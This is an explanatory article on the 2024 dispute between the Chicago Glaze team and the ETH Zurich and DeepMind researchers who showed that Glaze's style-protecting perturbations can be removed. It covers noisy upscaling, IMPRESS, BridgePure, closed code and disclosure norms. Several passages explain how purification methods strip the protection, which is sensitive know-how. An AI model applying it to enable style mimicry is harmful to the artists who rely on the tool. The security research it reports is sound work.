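# "Why I attack" and "Glazing over security": the 2024 dispute over attacks on Glaze

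## Glaze, its critics and the first attacks, 2021 to 2023

Researchers at the University of Chicago made Glaze, a free program that artists use to alter their pictures slightly before posting them, so that an image generator trained on the pictures learns the wrong style. In June 2024 four security researchers showed that anyone could undo this protection with off-the-shelf software. The Chicago team released an update, and the two groups then argued publicly about closed code, patches, disclosure, and whether breaking a protection tool helps or harms the artists who rely on it.

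Computer science professors Ben Zhao and Heather Zheng lead the Chicago group, the SAND Lab. Shawn Shan, then a doctoral student there, is first author of the paper on Glaze. Robert Hönig, Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr at ETH Zurich and Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, published the attack in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024).

Two posts state the attackers' side. Carlini's essay "Why I attack" is on his personal website, and the notes to a 2025 interview on the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever, *Cryptanalyzing LLMs with Nicholas Carlini*, link to it. "Glazing over security", on the blog of Tramèr's research group in Zurich, the SPY Lab, argues that the Glaze team's actions "may not be in the best interest of their users".

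### How a forger copies a style, and how Glaze interferes

Style mimicry means using an image generator to make new pictures in a particular artist's style. The crude way is to put the artist's name in the prompt. "A painting in the style of Greg Rutkowski" works because the common generators were trained on many pictures that carry Rutkowski's name. This tends to fail for less famous artists, so the forger (someone who copies a style without the artist's consent) has to fine-tune an existing model, which means training it a little further on a small set of the artist's pictures.

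*Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023) describes how a forger trains a model to imitate an artist's style. The forger downloads the artist's work, and as few as 20 pieces are enough. A captioning program writes a short description of each picture, and the forger adds the artist's name to every description, as in "mountain range by Vincent van Gogh". During training, one part of the model, the feature extractor, reduces each picture to a list of numbers, its features. Another part, the generator, learns to predict those features from the caption. Because every caption includes the artist's name, the generator comes to associate the name with what the pictures share, which is largely their style. Afterwards the forger types any subject plus the name, the generator predicts features to match, and a decoder turns them into a new picture. The training took about 18 minutes on a cheap consumer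 graphics card.

Glaze interferes with the features. It adds an adversarial perturbation, a small, calculated change that misleads a model while people see little difference. To compute one for a picture x, Glaze first picks a target style T that lies a fair distance from the artist's own. It then applies style transfer, a technique that repaints a picture in another style but keeps the subject and layout, and so obtains a repainted version Ω(x, T). Last, it searches for the perturbation δ that solves

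minimise ‖Φ(x + δ) − Φ(Ω(x, T))‖², while the visible change stays below p.

Here Φ is the feature extractor and p is a limit on visible change, which Glaze measures with LPIPS, a score that estimates how different two images look to people. The altered picture therefore has features close to those of the repainted one, but to a person it still looks much like the original. Zheng gave Scientific American the example of an illustrator with a bubbly, cartoonish style, whose work a model might interpret as something like Picasso's cubism.

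In 2020 the SAND Lab released Fawkes, a program that perturbs personal photographs so that facial recognition systems cannot learn a face from them. Artists later wrote to ask whether it could protect their work too, but according to the University of Chicago, simply adapting it was not enough. A face recogniser depends on a small number of features, while an image generator has to reconstruct the whole picture, so its features also encode objects, positions and colours. A perturbation that shifts all of these at once reaches the limit on how much it may alter the image before it has moved the style very far. Glaze avoids this by using a repainted version of the picture. The original and the repainted version have the same content, so they differ mostly in style, and Glaze can concentrate its changes there.

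### What the Chicago team claimed

Shan and colleagues asked artists to judge the results, and 1,156 took part in the first survey. Each participant saw an artist's real pictures beside a model's imitations and rated how well the protection had worked. Participants rated it successful under 5% of the time without Glaze and 93.3% of the time with Glaze at its standard strength. More than 92% of the artists said they were willing to post pictures with perturbations of that size. The success rate was still 87.2% when the artist had protected only a quarter of the pictures the forger trained on.

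The team also tried to defeat its own tool. It added random noise to protected pictures before training, compressed them, and ran clean-up and upscaling software on the resulting imitations. The protection rate never fell below 85.3%. The raters counted a bad imitation as a success for Glaze, which seems right, since a forger wants pictures good enough to use. But it also means that these percentages depend on how skilfully the team carried out each attack, because a clumsy countermeasure produces ugly pictures, which raise the score.

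The team warned in its paper that a later technique might overcome the perturbations and expose pictures that artists had already published, and said it was "under no illusion that Glaze will remain future-proof in the long run". It meant Glaze to give artists some protection while law and regulation caught up. The Glaze website also calls the tool "not a permanent solution". Despite these warnings, the team counted more than 740,000 downloads between Glaze's release in March 2023 and June. In August the paper won a Distinguished Paper Award and the Internet Defense Prize at USENIX Security, a leading academic conference.

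Security researchers who find a flaw in a product customarily follow coordinated disclosure (formerly called responsible disclosure), which means telling the maker first, allowing a fixed time for a fix, and only then publishing. This works best when the fix reaches the people the flaw exposed, as a software update usually does. A fix cannot reach a picture that a forger has already downloaded, and two of the 2024 attackers had based an argument on this fact in 2021.

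### The argument from facial recognition

*Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (2021), by Radiya-Dixit, Hong, Carlini and Tramèr, challenged Fawkes and a similar program, LowKey. The later dispute over Glaze involved some of the same people.

They objected that earlier work had treated the contest as a single round, in which the user perturbs some photographs, a company trains a model on them, and researchers check whether the model fails. In practice, users keep posting photographs and the company keeps collecting them. Either side may change its methods, but the user can never change a photograph that the company already has. The company moves second and can take as long as it likes, which Hönig and colleagues call the second-mover advantage. Because the company needs to find only one training method that works, a perturbation has to defeat every method that anyone will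 ever try on the picture.

The 2021 paper tested two ways of using the advantage. The first was for a company to adapt its model to the tools. Fawkes and LowKey were open to the public, so the researchers ran them on photographs of celebrities and trained a model to treat the perturbed and unperturbed versions of a face alike. The tools had raised an ordinary model's error rate to between 55% and 77% for protected users, compared with 8% for everyone else. The adapted model's error rate for protected users was no higher than average.

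The company can also wait for newer recognition models. An updated version of Fawkes, from April 2021, fooled the model it targeted 100% of the time but failed against MagFace, a newer model published that March. LowKey worked against MagFace but failed against a recognition system that the researchers built on CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images to text. Neither newer model had any special defence against perturbations.

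The most awkward result for the makers of such tools was that an update did little for existing users. The researchers took users who had protected half their photographs with the first version of Fawkes and half with the improved one. A model that the improved version alone had fooled every time now had an error rate of only 6%, because it could learn the users' faces from the older half. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues argued that this is not an arms race in the usual sense, since a better tool does not protect old photographs. They also thought that people who trusted the tools might post pictures they would otherwise have kept private and end up worse off, and they proposed legislation as the remedy.

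Shan and colleagues tested a version of the adaptive training against Glaze, and raters still judged the protection successful in at least 88.7% of ratings. The researchers attributed the difference from face recognition to what the two kinds of model produce. A face recogniser outputs a name, and weakening a perturbation is often enough to restore the right one, but an image generator outputs a picture, in which a weakened perturbation can still show as an incoherent blend of two styles. The adaptive training also damaged the picture quality.

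This answers one method reasonably well, but it does not deal with a forger who waits or who finds a method that leaves the quality intact, as the paper concedes when it discusses the future. Artists have one advantage that Fawkes users lacked. A face changes slowly, so a photograph from ten years ago still identifies its subject, while more than 81% of the artists in the Chicago survey said that their style had changed over their career. But only half of those artists worried less about the theft of their older styles. A forger who needs 20 pictures can also often find them among work that an established artist posted before Glaze existed, which Shan and colleagues list among the tool's limitations.

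### Spawning's test and IMPRESS

People began trying to break Glaze almost as soon as it came out. Shan and colleagues describe two attempts from the first three months that they considered serious. One used PEZ, a method that imitates a style from a single picture, and the other repeatedly smoothed the pixels of protected pictures. Neither worked in the Chicago team's tests.

Spawning, an organisation that collects artists' refusals to have their work used in AI training and passes them to developers, reported a different outcome in 2023. *We tested Glaze art cloaking* says its testers bypassed the tool in less than an hour. They protected eight public-domain works by Salvador Dalí with Glaze's default settings, then removed the perturbations with a process they did not name. They fine-tuned one model on the protected pictures and another on the cleaned ones, and asked both for a painting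 of a clock in the style they had learned, without naming Dalí. The testers thought the second model's pictures clearly looked like Dalí's work, and that the first model's pictures did too, to a lesser degree.

This is thin evidence, and Spawning twice called the judgement subjective. It used no outside raters and did not train a third model on the untouched paintings for comparison. Dalí was also an easy choice, since his work is likely to be in the original training data of any large image generator, and the Glaze team says that its tool is less effective for styles a model has already learned. Spawning also had a rival approach to promote. It estimated that glazing the 80 million images in its own opt-out programme would take one computer nearly 3,000 years, and said that artists would have to repeat the work whenever a new bypass appeared. This repeated labour is a form of the second-mover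 problem, and the objection holds whether or not the clock images are convincing. Spawning shared its findings with the Chicago team and did not describe the removal process in the post. The Glaze website lists two known attacks, neither of them Spawning's.

The first of the two that it does list is Cao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *IMPRESS*, a method of purification, which means processing a protected picture to remove the perturbation before training on it. IMPRESS exploits a side effect of Glaze. If one passes an ordinary picture through an image generator with no prompt, it comes back nearly unchanged. A glazed picture comes back noticeably different, because its features belong partly to another style. Cao and colleagues therefore searched for a picture x that meets two conditions: it survives the round trip, and it still looks like the protected picture. In symbols, they minimised

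‖x − D(E(x))‖² + α · max(LPIPS(x, x_protected) − Δ, 0),

where E and D are the generator's encoder and decoder, Δ is the visible change they allow, and α sets the weight of the second condition.

They tested this on paintings from WikiArt, a collection of mostly historical art, and used classifiers to decide whether an imitation belonged to the artist's genre. When the forger trained on clean paintings, the CLIP classifier found the right genre for 90.8% of imitations. Glaze cut this to 42.5%, and IMPRESS brought it back to 87.0%. Cao and colleagues also tried to strengthen Glaze by adding the round-trip condition to its calculation, but purification still restored the figure to about 82%. All of these experiments used a copy of Glaze rebuilt from the published paper, not the program that artists download.

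The Chicago team replied in December with *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS* (Shan, Wu and colleagues, 2023). They ran the attackers' code and objected first to the choice of artists. Generators have already learned the styles of Monet and Van Gogh, but they have learned far less about the working artists who need Glaze. When the team tried IMPRESS on the work of two such artists, Karla Ortiz and Kim Van Deun, the imitations had many visible flaws. IMPRESS also worked poorly on smooth, realistic paintings, even those by historical artists, and it blurred unprotected pictures.

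Their other main objection was to the scoring. A CLIP classifier will still label a very bad cubist painting as cubist, so the measure misses the damage that purification tends to cause. This is correct, though the attackers had taken the measure from the original Glaze paper, which used it to supplement human ratings and acknowledged the same limitation. Shan and colleagues said they had stopped relying on it in October 2023. But their reply gives no success rates. Its case against IMPRESS rests on sample pictures from four artists, which the reader has to judge by eye. They wrote that asking professional artists would be too expensive and that ordinary online raters often lack the expertise.

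They also asked whether Section 1201 of US copyright law, which forbids people to circumvent technical measures that control access to copyrighted work, might apply to countermeasures against Glaze, but they left the question open. If it does apply, researchers who publish attacks could be at legal risk, including Cao and colleagues, whom they thank in the reply for providing their code and discussing the attack before publication.

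By the end of 2023, IMPRESS was a plausible attack on Glaze, but its effectiveness had been poorly measured. Critics fairly objected to the measurement but offered little data of their own. Hönig and colleagues accepted the criticism but judged the main idea of IMPRESS sound. For their own test, they recruited human judges and chose five contemporary and five historical artists.

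## The June 2024 attack and the Glaze 2.1 update

Hönig and colleagues tested Glaze and two similar protection tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, against a forger of modest skill using existing software. Mist, like Glaze, shifts a picture's features towards those of a different image. Anti-DreamBooth, designed to stop people from generating fake pictures of someone, perturbs a picture so that an image generator makes large errors when trained on it. The researchers assumed, in the tools' favour, that the artist had protected every picture online, including older work.

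### Noisy upscaling and the other methods

Hönig and colleagues compare four methods with naive mimicry, in which a forger fine-tunes a model on the protected pictures without first trying to clean them. The first method adds a little random noise to each picture before training. DiffPure, a technique from earlier research, adds noise and then uses an image generator to remove it, with the aim of removing the perturbation too. IMPRESS++, the researchers' extension of IMPRESS, requires access to the model's inner workings. The fourth method, noisy upscaling, was the most successful.

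An upscaler is a program that enlarges a picture and adds plausible detail. Upscaling alone roughly preserves the perturbation in a protected picture, and so does adding noise alone. The Chicago team had tried compressing pictures before upscaling them, but Hönig and colleagues found that the upscaler magnified the blemishes left by compression, so they used random noise instead. The upscaler's developers had trained it on noisy pictures, so it had learned to remove noise while filling in detail. The noise presumably scrambles the faint pattern of the perturbation, and the upscaler then removes what is left along with the noise.

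The treatment took about three and a half minutes per picture on a professional graphics card. It does not require access to the image generator's internals, so a forger could use it with a commercial model whose owner offers fine-tuning as a service. Hönig and colleagues point out that the necessary software existed before the protection tools and that forgers may have been bypassing them from the start, though they give no evidence that any forger did.

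### How the study measured success

The five historical artists were Albrecht Dürer, Alphonse Mucha, Anna Ostroumova-Lebedeva, Edvard Munch and Edward Hopper. The researchers found five contemporary artists on ArtStation, a portfolio website, and checked that the generator, Stable Diffusion 2.1, could not already imitate them when given their names. For each artist they took 18 pictures, protected them with each tool, applied each method and fine-tuned a model on the result. Every model then produced pictures for the same ten prompts, which included "a shoe" and "a village in a thunderstorm".

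The judges were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. They saw samples of the artist's real work and two imitations of it. One imitation came from a model trained on protected pictures, and the other from a model trained on the same artist's unprotected pictures. They chose the one with the higher quality and, separately, the one that better fitted the artist's style. Five people judged each pair, which gives this formula for one artist, one tool and one method:

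success rate = 1/(10 · 5) × Σ (over prompts) Σ (over judges) 1[the judge prefers the imitation made from protected art]

The term in square brackets counts as 1 if the judge has that preference and 0 otherwise. In one example, Dürer's pictures were protected with Anti-DreamBooth and then cleaned with noisy upscaling. The resulting imitations received 21 of the 50 votes on quality, a success rate of 42%. A rate of 50% means the judges could not tell the forger's pictures from imitations of unprotected art, while a rate near 0% means the protection worked.

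Careless voting is a greater risk in this design than in most, because random clicks push the score towards 50%, which counts as a successful attack. The researchers added checks to filter out bad responses after answers in a pilot study were barely better than chance. The checks seem to have worked. When the forger made no attempt to remove Mist, only 9% of the quality votes went to the imitations of protected art, whereas random clicking would have produced about 50%.

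### What the judges preferred

The table gives the average success rate across the ten artists, with the votes on quality and style combined.

| Method | Glaze | Mist | Anti-DreamBooth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive mimicry | 26.5% | 14.2% | 16.7% |
| Random noise | 32.5% | 28.2% | 25.9% |
| IMPRESS++ | 31.6% | 34.5% | 30.4% |
| DiffPure | 34.8% | 36.6% | 28.8% |
| Noisy upscaling | 40.5% | 43.5% | 44.5% |
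| Best of the four for each prompt | 53.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |

Noisy upscaling was the best single method against every tool, with a median above 40% for each. The paper concludes that its best methods produce imitations that are, on average, indistinguishable from those made with unprotected art. This is slightly too strong for noisy upscaling alone, because judges still preferred the imitation of unprotected art in about three votes out of five when the tool was Glaze. Either some of the protection survived or the cleaning did some harm.

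The conclusion better fits the last row, where the forger tries all four methods and keeps the best result for each prompt. The forger gets four attempts, compared with one for the model trained on unprotected art, so a score above 50% does not mean that cleaned pictures are better training material than untouched ones. But a real forger could also make four attempts.

The results also bear on Shan and colleagues' objection that IMPRESS worked poorly for artists the generator did not already know. Across the three tools combined, noisy upscaling succeeded 42.2% of the time for historical artists and 43.5% for contemporary ones. For Glaze alone, the results for individual artists average 43.0% for the historical group and 38.0% for the contemporary group, a small difference in the direction Shan and colleagues would expect. Most of this difference comes from one contemporary artist, whose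 style the generator copied poorly even from unprotected pictures. Without that artist, the contemporary average is about 42%.

With only ten artists, one artist's result can move an average this much. Noisy upscaling against Glaze scored from 21% for the least vulnerable artist to 56% for the most vulnerable. Hönig and colleagues stress that the tools give artists no way to find out how vulnerable they are. Each artist's figure is also rough, since 42% of 50 votes could easily arise by chance if the true rate were 50%.

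The judges were also not artists. The researchers answer that lay people buy much of the digital art sold, so an imitation that convinces them can cost an artist business. This is reasonable with respect to lost sales, but artists might still notice differences in style that these judges missed. The researchers found artists reluctant to take part, though a few told them the methods were effective.

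### Why Glaze did worse than in its own study

Glaze was the weakest of the three tools against naive mimicry, in which the forger does nothing to remove the protection. Hönig and colleagues put the success rate of naive mimicry against Glaze at 30%. Their detailed results average 22.2% for quality and 30.8% for style, so 30% is a rather high summary, but even 22.2% is far higher than the original evaluation of Glaze would suggest.

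The researchers had to derive a comparable figure from that evaluation because it had not asked people to choose between two imitations. Shan and colleagues had reported that mimicry failed in 4% of cases with unprotected art and succeeded in 6% of cases with glazed art. A judge should prefer the imitation of glazed art only if that imitation succeeded or the other one failed, which would happen in at most 10% of cases.

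Hönig and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the fine-tuning script, the program that carries out the extra training. They used a standard script from Hugging Face, which hosts open models and software for running them. The Chicago team shared its own script, which used Stable Diffusion 1.5, although the Glaze paper had reported version 2.1. Hönig's team tried both scripts on the work of Stas Voloshin, an artist who posts as @nulevoy. The Chicago script produced substantially worse imitations even from unprotected pictures. Glaze worked against the Chicago script but was much weaker against the standard one, even though the standard script wasn't designed to defeat it.

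This is probably most of the explanation, though the comparison of scripts consists only of sample pictures from one artist. The two studies also asked different kinds of judges different questions, so the figures of 10% and 30% are not quite comparable. The cause matters less to an artist than the result, because the forger chooses which script to use.

### Notice, reply and patch

Hönig and colleagues notified the tools' developers before publishing. Mist's developers pointed them to a new version, and the researchers found that noisy upscaling still worked against it. Because the Chicago team would not share Glaze's code, the study used the public Windows program, version 1.1.1, at its strongest settings. After the study's judging had finished, the team released Glaze 2.0, which VentureBeat reported was 50% to 500% faster. In the release notes, the team also promised much better robustness,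 especially for smooth art such as anime and cartoons.

The researchers tested that promise on Voloshin, who draws in a cartoon style. They found that version 2.0 made more visible changes to the pictures but gave no better protection. Noisy upscaling removed the changes and still allowed "almost perfect style mimicry". They could not repeat the full study, so this finding rests on one artist and their own judgment of the pictures. It is good evidence against the claim about cartoons but weak evidence about other art, such as heavily textured painting.

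The Chicago team, which publishes its tools as the Glaze Project, replied in a note on its website. It thanked the researchers for "rigorously testing Glaze" and for responsibly disclosing the attack before making it public. The team's own tests had confirmed that the attack significantly affected the first version of Glaze and had some effect on 2.0. The team also announced Glaze 2.1, which contained "short term tweaks" to resist noisy upscaling and would be ready for download later the same day. It said a stronger update against attacks of this type would follow.

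Up to this point, events had stayed close to the usual course of coordinated disclosure. The teams disagreed about how much the attack damages the pictures and how much the patch could achieve.

### Does noisy upscaling destroy the style too?

The Glaze Project compares the attack to firing many small pellets at a picture and having an image generator fill the holes. The generator replaces both the perturbation and the artist's pixels with its own guesses, so by this account, removing more of Glaze also removes more of the artist's style. The team expected smooth, flat-coloured art to be the most vulnerable, and reported that the attack badly degraded faces, textured pictures and high-contrast work.

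The team first based these claims on its own implementation of noisy upscaling. It said it could not guarantee an exact match, but that its version reproduced the paper's results on Glaze 1.1. After the researchers shared their code, the team added new samples and acknowledged that this code "does produce better quality images". At least some of the damage in the first samples therefore came from the team's implementation.

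Hönig and colleagues had also tested for such damage directly. They ran two original works by each of six artists through noisy upscaling and asked judges to compare the treated and untreated versions. The judges preferred the treated version 50% of the time for quality and 48.3% for style. Twelve pictures are too few to show what happens to faces or thick brushwork, but there was no sign of general harm that an ordinary viewer would notice.

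The main experiment is even better evidence. Its judges compared finished imitations, which were already missing any detail that the cleaning had destroyed, so the forger's 40.5% average against Glaze accounts for any such loss. The scores varied widely, so the Chicago team seems to be right that the effect depends on the artist. But that is limited reassurance for illustrators who work in smooth, flat colours, whom the team itself describes as more exposed.

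### What Glaze 2.1 changed

Hönig and colleagues give no results for version 2.1 in their paper. They object that attackers have a second-mover advantage, because the update does not protect art that artists have already posted. The Glaze Project expects artists to update the program and "re-glaze their images as needed". Hönig and colleagues point out that an internet archive may still hold the earlier copy, and that new attacks could target 2.1.

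The Glaze Project describes Glaze 2.1, the version that matters for newly posted art, as "more resistant" to noisy upscaling on its main information page. To support this, it has published sample pictures covering detailed photographs, highly textured art and smoother work, but no success rates. Two outside teams have since published tests that involve 2.1, both using new removal methods.

Justin Lyu Kim and Kyoungwan Woo, of the California Academy of Mathematics and Science and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ran the earlier test. In *GLEAN* (2024), they trained a small model on 100,000 AI-generated artworks and their glazed versions to predict the perturbation in a glazed picture, so that they could subtract it. Twenty volunteers compared imitations of Gustave Doré, Rembrandt and Van Gogh. On average, they preferred imitations of the original pictures 45% of the time, of the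 cleaned pictures 40% and of the glazed pictures 15%.

This suggests that Glaze still gave some protection against a forger who didn't try to remove it, and that the cleaning removed most of that protection. But the study is small and uses famous historical artists, whom Glaze protects least. Kim and Woo say in one place that they trained on Glaze 2.1 and in another that they used varying versions, so the result cannot be attributed to 2.1 alone. They wrote to the Glaze team several times, received no answer and decided not to publish their code until the team replied.

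Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the University of Waterloo and the Vector Institute in Toronto ran a clearer test of Glaze 2.1 in *BridgePure* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2024). They considered a forger who has a few unprotected pictures by the artist, perhaps posted before the artist adopted Glaze or photographed in a gallery. The forger runs these through the public Glaze program to get a protected copy of each. A model trained on the matching pairs learns to reverse the change, and the forger uses it to clean pictures that are available only in protected form.

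The team tried this on 20 paintings by Voloshin, with his consent, using either five or ten pairs. A generator fine-tuned on the paintings protected with Glaze 2.1 produced images full of irregular patterns. Cleaning the paintings first removed the patterns. Wang and colleagues also found that noisy upscaling kept less of the paintings' fine detail than their own method did. This gives the Chicago team's complaint some support, although the comparison comes from the makers of a competing method. Here too, the evidence is one artist's work and a set of pictures that readers must judge for themselves. It shows that 2.1 could spoil a naive attempt at mimicry and that a forger with a handful of clean pictures could remove the protection. It is still unclear how 2.1 would fare against noisy upscaling in a study with ten artists and independent judges.

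*LightShed*, a 2025 USENIX Security paper, also reports success against Glaze with a related idea. Its method uses examples made with the public tools to learn the traces they leave in a picture, then removes those traces. In May 2026, the home page of the Glaze Project's *Glaze and Nightshade* site still offered version 2.1 as the current download.

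## The argument over closed code and the two posts, June and July 2024

By the end of June 2024 the two sides were arguing about each other's conduct as well as whether Glaze worked. On 27 June the SPY Lab published "Glazing over security", which criticised the tool's security and the Glaze team's actions. Carlini wrote "Why I attack" the same month to explain why he breaks other people's defences, according to the notes to Metacast's podcast interview, *Nicholas Carlini (Google DeepMind)*.

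The criticism of Glaze was consistent with the lab's other work. In April the lab had argued that tests of heuristic privacy defences, which have no mathematical guarantee, can be "highly misleading". Glaze also lacks such a guarantee. Nobody can prove that its perturbations will survive a method the Glaze team hasn't tried, so artists depend on what the team chooses to test and what it tells them.

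### How the team handled reports of attacks

The Chicago team responded fairly well to researchers who sent it a finished attack. It ran the code from Cao and colleagues and from Hönig and colleagues, and published its assessment of each attack.

The Glaze Project handled other reports less well. For example, it did not answer Kim and Woo's. It tells artists that there are "currently two known attacks", IMPRESS and noisy upscaling, which omits the work of Kim and Woo, BridgePure and LightShed. The University of Cambridge (2025) publicized LightShed in *AI art protection tools still leave creators at risk, researchers say*, which announced "significant weaknesses" in Glaze and its companion tool NightShade. An artist who relied on the Glaze Project's list would conclude that researchers had found no new attacks since June 2024.

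### What the team told artists

On the same page, the team lists seven things a forger might do to a glazed picture, such as screenshotting, resizing or compressing it, or adding noise, and says that none of them breaks Glaze. Each step does seem to achieve little by itself. But adding noise and then upscaling works much better than either does alone, which an artist would be unlikely to guess from the list.

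The team says that an attack will struggle unless it "knows exactly the dimension Glaze operates on", which differs from picture to picture. Noisy upscaling doesn't need to know this, since it treats every picture the same way. Further down the page, under risks and limitations, the team acknowledges that this attack had "significant results" on version 1.1. The team has therefore disclosed the attack but left up a reassuring explanation that the attack contradicts.

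The team was also less than fair to its critics. In its June reply, the Glaze Project said the key message of the attackers' paper was that nobody should release a protection tool that might later fail, because "imperfect protection is worse than no protection at all". Hönig and colleagues wrote that the existing tools "create a false sense of security", in a passage republished as HackerNoon's *Art Protection Tools Fail Against Advanced AI Mimicry Methods*. That is a claim about what artists believe, and it makes Glaze worse than nothing only for an artist who, because of Glaze, posts work that would otherwise have stayed offline. An illustrator who has to post to find clients loses little by using a weak tool, apart from processing time and some visible change to the pictures.

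The experts in ABC News' *Artists are taking things into their own hands to protect their work* took a middle position. They thought such tools make mimicry harder but don't solve the problem, and that newer AI models would probably be harder to mislead.

The Glaze team defended imperfect tools by comparing them to virus scanners, firewalls and spam filters, which are useful even though none is future-proof. The comparison is a good reply to anyone who demands perfection, but it fits poorly once an attack succeeds. Updating Glaze doesn't protect a picture that a forger has already saved, whereas an updated spam filter applies its new rules to the next message. Encryption is a closer comparison, since an eavesdropper can store a message today and wait for a method that breaks it.

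The team replied that most artists already understand they are in "an ongoing battle", and that the attackers "perhaps underestimate artists' resilience". The team may well be right about artists' determination, but determination does not solve the problem of saved copies.

### Does it matter that most of the tests used an older version?

The team also argued in its defence that the strongest evidence concerned an old version of the program. This is true, since the attackers had tried version 2.0 on only one artist's work.

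The older version matters more than the objection suggests, because artists had been posting pictures protected with it, and forgers may already have those pictures. A study of the older version measures how well they are protected. It is less informative about pictures that artists glaze later, so the objection has some merit.

The Chicago team had the code for the new program and, later, the attackers' code, so it was better placed than anyone to repeat the full study on Glaze 2.0 or 2.1. It published only sample pictures.

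### The case for keeping the code closed

The Glaze Project says it made the tool free "but not open source, so as to raise the bar for adaptive attacks", which are attacks designed with knowledge of the defence they target. The team does not appear to have a commercial reason for keeping the code closed. Zhao writes that the team is not interested in profit and that Glaze has "no business model". Research grants pay for its web version.

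The 2023 paper had already disclosed the general method, including the calculation that produces the perturbation. Releasing the code would also reveal the exact settings and the changes in later versions, such as the "short term tweaks" in 2.1. A forger who can program could then run the calculation quickly on thousands of pictures and look for a removal method suited to it. Keeping the code closed makes this harder, so the team's argument has some merit.

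The usual objection to closed code comes from cryptography. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch-born linguist who wrote about military ciphers, argued that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captures the machinery and learns how it works. Only the key, a short secret that users can easily change, should have to stay hidden. An army can replace a stolen key overnight, but to replace a stolen design it must re-equip everyone who uses it, and designs tend to leak. Security researchers criticize systems that rely on a secret design as "security by obscurity".

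A designer can follow Kerckhoffs's principle without publishing any code, by assuming that the enemy knows everything and still keeping the details private as an extra obstacle. Operators of spam filters commonly do this because spammers would otherwise test their messages against the rules. The Glaze team could defend its own secrecy in the same way. But secrecy mainly delays attackers, and a delay helps an artist much less than it helps the operator of a spam filter. A filter rule that stays secret for six months has blocked six months of spam. If a forger saves a picture today and someone works out how to clean it six months later, the artist has only delayed the forgery.

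Glaze also has nothing that works like a key. The perturbation differs from picture to picture, as a key might, but a forger doesn't need to recover it exactly, because a cleaned picture only has to be good enough to train on. Unlike an encrypted message, which is unreadable without the key, a glazed picture has to look almost normal to everyone who visits the artist's page, so people can see the style that Glaze is supposed to hide from a model. A program that can redraw the picture roughly as people see it has a good chance of removing the protection, even if its user has never heard of Glaze.

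This is more or less what happened in 2024. Noisy upscaling did not target Glaze's particular design, so closed code did not stop it, and open code would have made little difference.

### What a forger can learn from the program alone

Closed code should be a greater obstacle to attacks built specifically for Glaze, but anyone can download the program and compare a picture before and after Glaze alters it. Kim and Woo, the BridgePure team and the LightShed team all worked from such examples and didn't need to know how Glaze calculates its changes.

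Keeping the program closed may still slow such attacks. Spawning's 2023 estimate for glazing its whole collection implies about 20 minutes per image on one computer. At that speed, one computer would take almost four years to make 100,000 pairs, the number Kim and Woo used. Version 2.0 is faster and a forger can use several computers, but someone who could read and rewrite the code could probably speed it up further. BridgePure removes most of this advantage because it worked on Voloshin's paintings with only five or ten pairs, and a forger could make ten pairs in an afternoon even at the 2023 speed.

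To prevent this, the team would have to restrict the program as well as the code. It could do so through WebGlaze, which it launched in August 2023 for artists who work on phones or lack a powerful computer. WebGlaze runs on rented servers and is open only by invitation, so the team could limit how many pictures each account processes and watch for anyone who seems to be collecting pairs.

Even so, it would be an awkward solution. Any human artist who doesn't use generative AI can ask for a free invitation, and a forger could lie to get one. Artists would have to upload unprotected work to a server, whereas the desktop program runs on their own computers and sends no art to the team. Copies of the desktop program are also already in circulation. The team set up WebGlaze to make the tool easier to use, and using it to keep out forgers would work against that purpose.

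### What closed code costs researchers

Closed code has probably hindered researchers more than forgers. A forger needs one method that produces good pictures and does not care why it works, but researchers want to know what failed and whether the result will hold for the next version. Cao and colleagues tested a rebuilt copy of Glaze, so their figures may not hold for the program that artists download. Outsiders can test 2.1 by attacking its output, but they would need the code to learn what the tweaks are and whether those tweaks address noisy upscaling in general or just the implementations that the team tried.

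A case from the month before the Glaze attack shows why access to code matters. In *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, Carlini (2024) examined a defence that a leading security conference had accepted for publication. It was meant to protect against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model misclassify them. Carlini found a bug in the code the researchers had used to test their defence. After he changed one line, his attack reduced the model's accuracy to 0%. Without that code he might still have broken the defence, but he could hardly have shown exactly why the researchers had thought it worked.

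Private exchanges of code had already helped in the dispute over Glaze. The attackers' code led the Chicago team to correct its first impression of noisy upscaling, and the team's fine-tuning script helped the attackers explain why the two studies' results differed.

The team could extend this practice to Glaze itself by showing the code to a few outside researchers who agree not to share it. This would carry some risk of a leak, but it would still keep the code from most forgers and give artists an independent opinion of each new version. The risk seems small compared with the benefit, since the later attacks needed only the public program. The team has a weak but reasonable case for withholding the code from the general public, and a weaker one for withholding it from every outside researcher.

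### Carlini's reasons for attacking

Carlini said in a January 2025 interview that he wrote "Why I attack" because people were angry with him for breaking defences. He said that he attacks systems because he enjoys it and is good at it, but that he also requires the work to be a net benefit.

Enjoyment and skill explain why someone chooses this career over another, but they give artists no reason to welcome the results, so the justification has to rest on the last condition. Carlini judges for himself whether his work meets that condition, and someone who enjoys finding attacks has an incentive to overestimate their benefits. The Glaze team has a similar incentive when it assesses its own tool.

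Some of Carlini's other attacks meet the condition more easily. His interview with Latent Space, a technology podcast, includes segments on stealing OpenAI's models through the interface it sells to programmers and on recovering the data that companies trained their models on. Security Cryptography Whatever mentions attacks that led OpenAI to turn off some features. OpenAI runs its models on its own servers, so once it turned a feature off, nobody could attack through it. By exposing the defence at the security conference, Carlini also warned other researchers not to build on something that didn't work.

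Many people already relied on Glaze, and no update could protect the pictures they had already posted. The benefit of publishing therefore depends largely on whether artists heard about the weakness and responded, for example by keeping more work offline. The harm depends on how many forgers learned the method from the paper and would not have found it on their own.

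## Whether publishing attacks helps or harms artists, 2025 and 2026

Coordinated disclosure is a poor fit for Glaze, because no notice period can protect a picture that a forger has already saved.

In the January 2025 interview on Metacast, Carlini described how software researchers settled on a custom for disclosing bugs. Around 2000, some announced every bug immediately, to warn other programmers and put pressure on the maker, while others told only the maker. The compromise was to tell the maker first and publish after a deadline. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' software, allows 90 days, but only seven if attackers are already using the flaw. Researchers gave Intel and other companies longer for Spectre and Meltdown, two processor flaws that were unusually hard to fix.

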